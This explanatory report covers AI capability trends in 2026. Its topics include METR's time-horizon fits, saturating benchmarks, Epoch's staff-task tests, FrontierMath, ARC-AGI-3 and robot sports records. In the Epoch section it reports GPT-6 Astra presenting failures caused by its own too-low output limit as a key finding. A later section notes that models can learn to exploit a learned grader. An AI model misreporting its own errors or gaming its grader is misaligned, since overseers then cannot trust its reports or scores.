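| Two parts, both exponentials | 2,875 |

With horizons in minutes, an error of 27 means that the sigmoid typically misses by about 5 minutes, and 340 means that METR's curve misses by about 18. This comparison favours the sigmoid, which was fitted to minimise errors in minutes, while METR's line was fitted to minimise errors in the logarithm, which are roughly percentage errors. METR estimated GPT-4's horizon at 5.4 minutes. Putting it at zero would add very little to a curve's total error in minutes, but the error would be infinite on a logarithmic scale. The table's results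 therefore depend almost entirely on the recent models, which have horizons of one to three hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, that their two-part model has more parameters than METR's line, and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it.

Their theorem covers any number of components. It multiplies together *k* sigmoids with evenly spaced inflection points, at least two units of time apart:

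```
f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα),    α ≥ 2
```

Well before the first inflection, *f* grows like *e*^(*kx*). Between the first and last inflections, *f* is roughly exp(−(α/2)(*k* − *x*/α)²). It still rises steeply there, but its relative growth rate falls from *k* to zero, dropping by one as each component flattens. After the last inflection, *f* is at least a quarter of its maximum, so it can at most quadruple.

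This pattern would look roughly exponential on a noisy chart, but its doubling times get longer, whereas METR's have been getting shorter. The two-part model can do better, because reasoning contributes nothing until it is invented and then speeds up growth. If three inventions each multiplied the horizon by 16 over two years and then added nothing, with each one starting as the last ran out, the horizon would double every six months for six years, rise 4,096-fold, and then stop growing. Extrapolating the trend would have given correct forecasts until growth stopped.

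### The ceiling of the fitted sigmoid

A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, so doubling the horizon at the fit's inflection point, 6 June 2025, gives an estimate of the ceiling. On the original tasks, OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July, had one of 109 minutes. A straight line between the two gives 103 minutes on 6 June, so the ceiling should be about 206 minutes, or just under three and a half hours.

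The errors of fit also limit how far off this estimate can be. The fifteen squared errors average 27 and so add up to about 410, which means no single error can exceed about 20 minutes. The curve was therefore at most 129 minutes when Grok 4 came out, and lower a month earlier, so the ceiling is below twice 129 minutes, or 4.3 hours.

METR's December 2025 estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model that was not among the 15, was already higher. It was 289 minutes on the original tasks, though the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Stronger evidence came two months later with its successor, Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for that model, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

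The sigmoid does slightly better on the revised tasks. On those tasks, o3 has a horizon of 121 minutes and GPT-5, from August 2025, has a horizon of 214 minutes. The same calculation then gives a ceiling of about 5.4 hours, which is just above the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 but less than half the central estimate. The single sigmoid has failed, unless nearly all the error in the newer measurements is in the same direction.

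The two-part model is harder to dismiss, because its forecasts are much the same as those of METR's exponential until about July 2026. But both forecasts were too low. A doubling every seven months from 50 minutes in February 2025 gives a horizon of only four to five hours by July 2026, and Opus 4.6 had more than twice that in February 2026. Cotra, who now works at METR, also guessed too low. In January 2026 Cotra calculated that the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and guessed 24 hours to allow for the recent speedup. By March Cotra thought this much too conservative.

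The early ceiling no longer holds, but progress may still come in separate waves. The newest wave may be bigger than Ge and colleagues supposed, or another may have already begun. METR rejects logistic curves partly because it has seen no slowdown, and partly because early data hardly constrain the ceiling. The second reason is a good reason to ignore any particular ceiling read off the chart, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

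### Saturation

A test saturates when the best systems do so well on it that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation makes the measurements on METR's chart imprecise, rather than flattening the curve as it does on an exam. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, and METR is running out of such tasks.

Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. People completed only five of the 31 under timed conditions, and the lengths of the others are estimates. Since May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The top of the interval for Opus 4.6 is 12 times the bottom, a gap equal to about 16 months of progress even at the faster doubling time of 130.8 days. If growth had slowed sharply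 or sped up in early 2026, this suite might not have shown it for a long while.

Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. A three-month task requires at least one person to work on it for three months, and preferably several people, some of whom will fail. A program must also be able to check the answer, and few three-month projects end with a clear right answer.

Tasks may not get harder at a constant rate as they get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. It finds that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Somewhere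 beyond 30 hours, difficulty could level off again, and a small improvement in models would then lengthen horizons sharply. It could also rise steeply, and horizons would then seem to stop growing even while models improved steadily.

They don't dispute the exponential growth so far. When they plotted their estimate of each system's ability without converting it into human time, the points fell almost exactly where METR's do.

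### What the horizons leave out

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people are rough. Nguyen and Fithian note that for 29 per cent of the tasks, METR had to use an expert's estimate instead of a timed result. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculates the trend with the uncertainty about human times included. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. In every check, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent.

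If every human completion time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the line on the logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the percentage error varies with task length. ErnestScribbler suggests that more skilled people may have done the harder tasks, which the published data can't rule out. They would have finished sooner than typical professionals, so the measured times for long tasks would be too short and the true trend would be steeper than METR's.

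A more common complaint is that the tasks are too tidy. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and the people METR times know no more about the background than a new contractor would. When METR tested real problems from its own software work, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An hour on METR's scale can therefore be as little as three minutes of an experienced employee's time.

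Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the environment changes while the model works. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at a similar pace on both. METR later found that models perform substantially worse when their work is scored on its overall quality, not only on whether it passes an automatic check.

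The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between tests and real work is enormous. Naam compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal use of AI. For 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives the best models an 80 per cent horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. When Naam uses the same models on both sides of the comparison, the ratios fall to 33 and 41.

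Much of this gap could come from how people time and score the work. If the companies measure a task by how long their own experienced staff would need, that alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Tasks that are impossible for reasons unrelated to their length, such as a missing password, could add more. If 15 per cent of real tasks fail this way, a model has to succeed on 94 per cent of the rest to reach 80 per cent overall, which shortens the horizon by another factor of five on the typical curve above. Together, these two effects could produce ratios of 33 and 41. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted, and neither effect explains that unless it grew stronger over those months. Four months is a short time to judge a trend, but if the slower growth continues, it will be a serious problem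 for anyone who reads METR's chart as a forecast about jobs.

The other large gap is in fields other than software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In video understanding, the time a task took humans barely predicted whether the AI would get it right, so a time horizon meant very little there. The speedup may cover fewer fields than the growth does. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can use reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers.

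### Slower progress on workplace tasks

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) estimate that AI's failure rate on ordinary text-based workplace tasks halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. This rate measures something different from the horizon, which doubles every four to seven months, so the longer interval does not necessarily mean slower progress.

On METR's typical curve, a fivefold longer time horizon multiplies the odds of success on a given task by four. Halving the failure rate from 50 to 25 per cent triples the odds, from 1:1 to 3:1, which requires the horizon to grow about 3.6-fold. That takes a year if the horizon doubles every 196.5 days and eight months if it doubles every 130.8 days. Measured by failure rate, progress on METR's tasks is still faster, but only by a factor of about two to four.

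Some of what remains is probably real, because a program can grade a solution to a programming problem but not a delicate email to a customer.

Task length also matters less in the workplace. Nguyen and Fithian cite a study by Mertens and colleagues in which the time a task takes humans was a poor predictor of AI success on a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Where that is so, a modest gain in reliability can greatly lengthen the horizon. Suppose a task five times as long lowers the odds of success by a factor of only 1.2. Halving the failure rate from 50 to 25 per cent would multiply the horizon by about 16,000. If the halving took two and a half years, the horizon would double roughly every nine weeks, twice as fast as METR's trend since 2023, although the only practical change would be the halved failure rate.

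If the slower trend continues, AI will also surpass people. Suppose AI fails at 40 per cent of a set of tasks and trained workers fail at 5 per cent. AI's failure rate would have to halve three times to match theirs, which would take between 6.6 and 8.4 years. The trend might not last, because the last few per cent of failures may have causes that better models don't fix, such as misunderstanding what a manager meant.

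### How far the trends can be extended

Kwa and colleagues extended their trend line and projected that AI would reach a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings short of a month. AI would reach a month by the middle of 2027 at the faster rate and by early 2028 at the slower one, for tidy software tasks and a 50% success rate.

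Forecasts over a year or two have some support, since the trend has lasted through several changes in how companies build models, and recent errors have mostly been on the cautious side. The trend is much weaker evidence about a distant ceiling. On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has fallen by a fifth when the curve reaches a fifth of its ceiling. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which is wide enough for a slowdown of that size to go undetected. The data up to Opus 4.6 would therefore have been equally compatible with a ceiling of 60 hours (a week and a half of work), a ceiling of 60,000 hours, or no ceiling. More years of data can raise the lowest ceiling that fits, but can't rule out a ceiling altogether.

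Extending the trend also assumes that spending on computers will keep growing.

Even a time horizon that grew indefinitely would not quite show that machines exceed people. The horizon is measured in human time, so every task must be one that a person can do, or at least one for which an expert can estimate how long a person would take. A model with a horizon of a thousand hours completes half the tasks that take people that long. Its horizon would be the same whether it did those tasks better than people or worse but well enough to pass.

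## Tests of machines against people on cognitive work

By late 2026, tests comparing AI with people on cognitive work gave very uneven results. AI had helped to prove a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 160 years, but no model could do the ordinary work of one research group to the standard the group sets for its employees.

### Mathematics and physics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits the error in a standard formula for estimating how many primes there are below any number *x* to roughly √*x* times the logarithm of *x*. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the estimate can be off by at most 1.1 million.

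The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a program checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that computer checks confirmed both this proof and a later version of only 76,000 lines. The human comparison group is everyone who has tried to prove the hypothesis since 1859. Nobody can rerun that contest now, but people and machines can still compete to prove other open conjectures.

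FrontierMath Tier 4, run by Epoch AI, is a fixed set of very hard problems with known answers. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), the best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

Someone had to solve each problem to write the answer key, so the problem writers would together get full marks. The model would almost certainly score far higher than any single mathematician, because hardly anyone could solve all of the problems.

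*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in physics and compared its final answers with human solutions. The model got 49 right, including several that were first marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions. On those problems it beat the answer key, which is possible only where the key is wrong. A typical problem would take a world expert up to about a day, while the model's answers cost under $3 each on average, so the model is also much cheaper. But these were well-defined calculations, and someone had already chosen questions that were worth asking and had answers.

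### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation builds tests on which ordinary people do well and machines do badly. Its ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games without instructions, so players have to work out the goal and how to reach it by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human baseline. When the test launched in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1 per cent.

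Six months later GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent. OpenAI quotes Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation as saying that the model beat the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent in a run that the foundation verified.

Both runs used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent. MindStudio, a software company, explains on its blog that products such as ChatGPT normally preserve a model's reasoning between steps, as the adapted setup does. People also keep their train of thought between moves, so the adapted setup is fairer for comparing a machine with a person. It is a poor setup for measuring progress because OpenAI's chart puts the new score next to those of older models that ran under less favourable conditions, as MindStudio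 points out.

### Staff work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI has also tested models on the work of its own staff. It describes its method as picking tasks that people do regularly, seeing how well AI does them, and repeating the test as models improve. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over his job to AI. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the AI failed all of his tasks, though Ho expected this to change by the end of the decade.

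In October Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It graded the results against a list of what it would expect from an employee, with 100 per cent meaning that Epoch could safely leave the task to the machine. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent, and Hong and colleagues write that a manager would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In November Hong ran the test on six models, including the two newest leaders, and none met the employee standard (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

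Models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low an output limit for the models under test, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of Epoch's graphic style, whereas a staff designer made a clean one.

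A model can score 65 per cent on average and still rarely complete a whole task correctly. Suppose a task has ten rubric items and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. At 65 per cent per item, it gets all ten right about once in 75 attempts. At 90 per cent it does so about a third of the time, and at 99 per cent nine times out of ten. Real rubric items differ in difficulty and aren't independent, but the example shows how a model could improve for years without taking over any tasks, and then take over many within a short time. Epoch has already removed one task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart at the first try.

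This test compares machines with the standard an employer expects, not with scores that people achieved. Employees sometimes fall short of that standard, so competing against their actual first drafts would be easier for the machines. Employees also know the house style and each other's habits, so a skilled outsider might fail some of the same tasks. Still, an employer who wants to replace an employee needs usable work, and this test measures that more directly than FrontierMath does.

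### METR's judgment tasks

In their November update, Kinniment and colleagues at METR also added tasks that a program can't grade. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers scored, and the researchers didn't consider any of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

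According to the same summary, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. This seems to conflict with the verdict that no design was useful. Perhaps a design can be competent enough to clear the bar without being useful enough for METR to run.

Philosophy has no standard for grading answers except what people think of the arguments. If a test rewards agreement with a panel of experts, a machine with better judgment than the panel would lose marks for it. Such a test can show that machines are behind people or have caught up, but it can't easily show that they are ahead. The same is true of any measure that uses human opinion as the final standard.

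### Why checkable tasks come first

The usual explanation for these uneven results is reinforcement learning. For example, a model might attempt a programming problem a thousand times, and a program runs each solution to see whether it works. If 40 attempts succeed, the training adjusts the model so that the steps in those 40 become more likely. This method doesn't require anyone to know how to solve the problem, as long as a program can check the solutions.

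This needs an enormous number of marks. A program that takes one second per answer can mark 86,400 answers a day, and a company can run thousands of copies. An expert who spends half an hour on each proposed evaluation can mark 16 in a working day. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was the right choice, and even then people may disagree.

Developers can train a second model to imitate the expert's marks, which restores the speed. But the first model may then learn to produce whatever the second model scores highly, including work that the expert would have marked down.

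Scores that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra and the model before it, GPT-5.6 Sol, fit this explanation in part:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench (working out what a program does without its source code) | 55.9% | 88.0% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| OpenAI's internal design tasks | 47.4% | 50.0% |
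| HealthBench Professional (medicine) | 60.5% | 63.4% |

SRE-Bench and the design tasks started at similar levels, but the SRE-Bench score rose by 32 points and the design score by less than three. The medical score hardly changed, and neither did the score on DeepSWE, although software is the standard example of checkable work. The score on professional tasks more than doubled, and OpenAI says it trained the model specifically for professional environments. Gains therefore seem to depend on what a company chooses to train on, as well as on how easily a program can check the answers.

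Epoch AI found no speedup in AI progress on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools. A program can score the results, but recent training has not focused on that setup. The researchers caution that they have only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

OpenAI's internal figures fit even less well with the simple account, in which AI does best at work that is easy to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeed at an estimated 79 per cent of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involve writing the code that serves a finished model to users. One would expect the reverse, because serving code is relatively easy to test (it either returns the right output quickly or doesn't), while watching a training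 run for signs of trouble seems to take more judgment. The serving tasks may be harder or longer.

### How much people helped

Levent Alpöge guided the approach to the Riemann hypothesis until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Together, a mathematician and a machine outperformed mathematicians who had no such machine. Anthropic's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is a clearer case of a machine outperforming people, because its model found the core algorithm with no human input.

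For more than a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this bound to 240, and OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra "helped establish" a bound of 186. It isn't clear from this wording how much of the credit belongs to the model.

People supplied the question even where the machine worked alone. Riemann's conjecture was famous because generations of mathematicians had decided that it mattered. Choosing the question is a considerable help, and models have done badly at it in METR's and Epoch's tests. OpenAI divides the work in the same way. In September, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still judge which ideas and results to pursue.

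Leaving more of the work to agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that top researchers at OpenAI run up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day with them. This is far more than almost anyone earns in a day, although one researcher may be directing many agents at once.

### Whether the gap will close

People who expect the gap to close can also point to improvement where machines are weak. Models went from clearly below METR's bar to borderline above it in a year. EconoTimes reports that between March and October, the share of tasks that agents at OpenAI finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. On the shorter tasks, the odds of success nearly tripled in those seven months. If they kept growing at that rate, agents would finish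 95 per cent of these tasks by about the middle of 2028. OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Mowshowitz adds that METR, in its study of Anthropic, saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further.

Naam, however, attributes part of the gap between benchmark forecasts and the companies' internal figures to mechanical grading, which biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. Epoch's results also support this view, because the models that lead its capabilities index still failed its staff tasks.

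Both sides accept that models are worse at open-ended work today, but they disagree about whether training can make them good at it. Any scoring rule can in principle serve as a training target, which favours the view that it can, at least for measurable abilities. Epoch's rubric, for instance, turns a vague question about good work into a list of items that a grader can tick. For such tasks the obstacle is the cost and speed of grading, and both can improve.

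This doesn't tell us how long it will take, and higher scores may not mean better work. According to Newsroom America, METR's Matt Putz expects that trends on hard-to-verify tasks will remain difficult to establish. The argument may therefore go on for some time, even if one side is already right.

### How fast people learn, and whether easy tests are running out

On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than the human baseline to master most levels, so it learns a new game at least as quickly as people do. But it has had far more preparation. Someone who reads a 100,000-word book every week for 60 years reads about 310 million words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words), about as much text as 36,000 such readers would read. People also learn from sight, sound and touch, so the comparison is rough.

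This difference doesn't lower the machine's score on most tests, because scoring rules ignore how much a test-taker studied. It matters in a new field, or in an office with its own way of doing things, where there may be only a few dozen examples to learn from. The cluttered chart at Epoch was a failure of this kind. Models also mostly start afresh, while an employee remembers last month's corrections. Developers are working on substitutes for this memory. OpenAI has given GPT-6 Astra an experimental feature that lets it keep notes during long coding jobs and search through its earlier work.

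Short puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines seem to be running out. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 per cent in May 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 95 per cent 16 months later. The next test in the series, ARC-AGI-3, stayed hard for machines for six months on the adapted setup. Epoch AI found that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 per cent of runs at its basic difficulty.

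Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks that can be done with a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many of those tasks. Mollick says the remaining weaknesses are harder to identify than before because they are no longer simple errors or made-up facts.

Cheap tests that people win have become harder to write, but such tests were never a fair sample of what people do. The newsletter Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks consist of well-defined, self-contained tasks with easily verified answers, which are convenient for both testing and training models. The cognitive tests that people still win tend to be slow and expensive, with experts reading every answer. Cheap tests that people win are easier to find among physical tasks, such as loading a dishwasher in an unfamiliar kitchen,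 which almost any adult can do.

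## Robots against people, in contests and at work

In 2026 humanoid robots beat five men's world records in running and jumping, but as of October that year no robot could reliably do a household's laundry.

### The athletic records

On 19 April a robot called Lightning, built by the Chinese phone maker Honor, ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 the month before. The robot found its own way round the course, according to The Next Web's *A humanoid robot just beat the human half-marathon world record* (2026). *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon* (Jones, 2026) reports that a second Lightning, under remote control, finished two minutes sooner, but the organisers gave the title to the autonomous one.

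In August more than 2,000 robots entered the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing. The games had 30 sports events and 21 work events (Gil, *The Robots Beat Usain Bolt, Then Met Their Match*, 2026). On the first day Tiangong Ultra, a robot from the Beijing company X-Humanoid, ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58. Three days later it ran 8.86 (ABC News, *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record*, 2026), and its final and fastest time was 8.64 (AsiaOne, *China's record robotic strides show the limits of human speed*, 2026). Another robot cleared 2.88 metres in a standing high jump (People's Daily, *Beyond new records, China's humanoid robots better integrate into life*, 2026). The human record, with a run-up, is 2.45 metres.

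A year earlier, these robots were far from matching human records. Only six teams finished the 2025 half-marathon, and operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The other 2025 results below come from CP24's *Robots can outrun humans, but can they plug in a cable?* (2026), Popa's *A humanoid robot just beat Usain Bolt's 100m record* (2026), and TechRadar's *Robots have smashed human world records for the 100m sprint*.

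| Event | Best robot in 2025 | Best robot in 2026 | Men's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 metres | over 20 s | 8.64 s | 9.58 s |
| 400 metres | 88 s | 38.15 s | 43.03 s |
| Half-marathon | over 2.5 hours | 50:26 (48:19 by remote control) | 57:20 |
| High jump | 0.95 m | 2.88 m | 2.45 m |

The robots competed in their own categories under their own rules, which let teams control them remotely in the jumping events. Honor lengthened its sprinter's legs by 10 centimetres before the Games. The robot that won the half-marathon had liquid cooling, according to PBS (2026).

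Other differences favoured Bolt. He started from blocks, which let a sprinter push off horizontally, while Tiangong Ultra started upright. In its first record run, the robot also took almost a second to start moving. Iain Hunter, a sport scientist who works with the American athletics team, told AsiaOne that Bolt would have reached the five-metre mark almost two seconds ahead. The robot made up the time with short, very fast steps, more than 50 of them to Bolt's 41, and it didn't slow down at the end, whereas even the best human sprinters tire in the last 20 metres.

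Most of the sprinting robots crashed into a padded wall behind the finish, and one caught fire, according to Randolph, in *The humanoid robot 'Olympics' is as ridiculous as it is impressive*. Many commentators took this as proof that the robots can't stop safely. But CP24 reports that the organisers had placed the padding only several metres past the line. If that means five metres, a robot running at 12 metres a second would have to brake at

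```
12² / (2 × 5)  =  14.4 metres per second, every second
```

This is about one and a half times the acceleration of gravity, and rubber soles can't usually grip that well, so Bolt would have hit the padding too. A fair test of braking would give both runners 30 or 40 metres, and the robot might still do badly. Parunchaya Jamkrajang, a sports scientist at Mahidol University in Thailand, points out that nobody has yet seen a sprinting robot detect an obstacle and slow down on its own.

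More broadly, roboticists were unimpressed because the track is flat, the robot knows where to go, and nothing unexpected happens. Rodney Brooks, an emeritus professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who has built humanoids since 1992, warned after the half-marathon that people who see a robot do one thing well assume it has a human's general competence. Jonathan Roberts, a professor of robotics at Queensland University of Technology, considers the non-sporting events the true test, because they require a robot to recognise when something has gone wrong and work out what to do next.

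Their criticism is about what else the robots can do, so it doesn't affect the records. Tiangong Ultra won on two legs, so machines are ahead on this measure even when the rules exclude wheels.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec expected locomotion and hand-eye coordination to be among the last human abilities that computers would match. He had made a similar observation in 1988, which *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics* (Jayakumar, 2023) quotes from an article in The Atlantic. Computers already excelled at mathematics, chess and intelligence tests, but a one-year-old could see and move about better than any of them. In 1994 the psychologist Steven Pinker put it more briefly: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". People now call this Moravec's paradox.

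The usual explanation is evolution. Our ancestors had to climb, grasp and throw to survive, but hardly any had to solve equations, so human brains do the physical tasks very well and without conscious effort. Because we aren't conscious of how we pick up a cup, we underestimate how much computation it takes and can't write down the method for a machine.

Much of AI's recent progress fits Moravec's paradox. The robotics company Physical Intelligence notes in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) that language models can solve gold-medal problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad but can't pick up a pencil to write down the answers. The running records fit less well. Animals were running hundreds of millions of years before any of them used tools, so if the age of a skill decided how hard it is to build, running should have been harder for engineers than peeling an orange,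 but it turned out to be much easier.

Physical Intelligence suggests that a shortage of data better explains the paradox. Machines can learn many skills that nobody knows how to program, given enough examples. The internet is full of text but has almost no records of what hands feel and do.

Robots can learn to run despite the shortage because a computer can simulate running. A leg is a set of rigid parts, the floor is hard, and a program can score every attempt by its speed. Global Times' *Robot's viral 'face-covering' sprint at 2nd World Humanoid Robot Games is 'spontaneous'* (2026) describes how this worked for a smaller X-Humanoid robot that won a 400-metre final. The engineers had planned a human arm swing, but after many rounds of trial and reward in simulation, the robot ran with its hands held up near its face, which kept its shoulder joints from overheating. Nobody had to know in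 advance that this would suit the robot. Wet cloth, grease and orange peel are much harder to simulate accurately than a leg on a hard floor.

People also tend to cite examples of the paradox that are surprising. They rarely mention that moving identical boxes along a conveyor belt is easy for both people and machines, or that forecasting next year's exchange rates is hard for both. The famous examples are therefore not good evidence of how strong the pattern is across all tasks, and the paradox is a poor guide to which ability machines will acquire next. A better guide seems to be whether developers can simulate a task and score the attempts automatically.

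### Table tennis under competition rules

Under the paradox, table tennis should be hard for machines because it demands quick perception and precise movement. But if robots' success depends on how easily a task can be simulated and scored, they should do well at it, because a flying ball obeys fairly simple physics and every point has a clear winner.

They do. Ace is a robot arm from Sony's AI division that learned to rally by reinforcement learning in simulation. In April 2025 it beat elite amateur-level players but lost to professionals. Robohub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026) describes it as the first robot to beat elite players in a competitive physical sport. A year later it was beating professionals as well. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports matches under official competition rules against eight players with a current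 or recent world ranking. Licensed umpires from outside the company officiated when Ace played these four:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Share won by Ace |
|---|---|---|
| Miu Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% |

In the other matches, which had no outside umpires, Ace usually beat three of the players but never beat Ono, a man whose best ranking was 296th. Sony AI concludes that Ace can consistently outperform professionals. This fairly describes its results against women, but its results against men were mixed, and none of the men had ever ranked higher than 99th. Hirano guessed that Ace could reach the top ten among women and around 50th among men. The best human players are still better than robots at table tennis.

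The conditions helped Ace in some ways. It sees the ball through nine cameras around the court (Fortune, 2026), while a person sees it with two eyes from one end of the table. All the opponents were also playing Ace for the first time. Hirano said that she normally spots a player's weaknesses by guessing what they expect, and that this was impossible against a robot. Professionals usually study their rivals, so someone who practised against Ace for a month might do considerably better, though Ace might also improve in that time.

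Much of Ace's improvement came from retraining. Sony AI doubled the size of the network that chooses the strokes, to about 4.5 million weights (its adjustable numbers), and trained it on shots from earlier matches. It also made the arm more than four kilograms lighter and fitted stronger motors. Ace now hits the ball about as fast as the professionals do but can't produce their most extreme spin, a specific weakness that engineers can work on. However, Ace depends on good opponents for part of its training data, because the company had to play professionals to find out what their shots were like.

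### How robots learn to use their hands

Dexterity is skill at handling varied objects with hands or grippers, including by touch. Most work on it now uses vision-language-action models. These control a robot by the same kind of prediction that a language model uses to produce the next word of a text, working from images and words (Perlo, Robev and colleagues, *Embodied AI*, 2025).

Training usually starts from a network that has already learned from pictures and text on the web, so it can recognise a sponge and knows what people use it for. Operators then perform tasks through the robot. In one common arrangement they hold a second copy of the robot and move its arms, and the first copy follows. A computer records what the cameras saw, the instruction, and every movement. In its simplest form, the training then reduces this error:

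```
error  =  average of (a − π(o, i))²

a  =  the movement the operator made
o  =  what the cameras saw
i  =  the instruction, such as "fold the shirt"
π  =  the network, which predicts the movement
```

A network that has learned well can fold a shirt that lies slightly differently from any shirt in the recordings. But if the shirt lies in a way no operator ever dealt with, the network's prediction may be poor. The next image will then be even less like the recordings, and the errors can build up.

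The roboticist Benjie Holson listed several weaknesses of this method in a blog post, which Brooks quotes at length in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The operator can't feel the forces at the robot's wrists and can do little more with its fingers than open and close them. Robot hands also have nothing like the dense touch sensors of human skin. These limits make the operator clumsy, and a network that imitates the operator will be clumsy too. Holson guessed from videos that the resulting movements are accurate to between one and three centimetres, which is good enough for folding towels.

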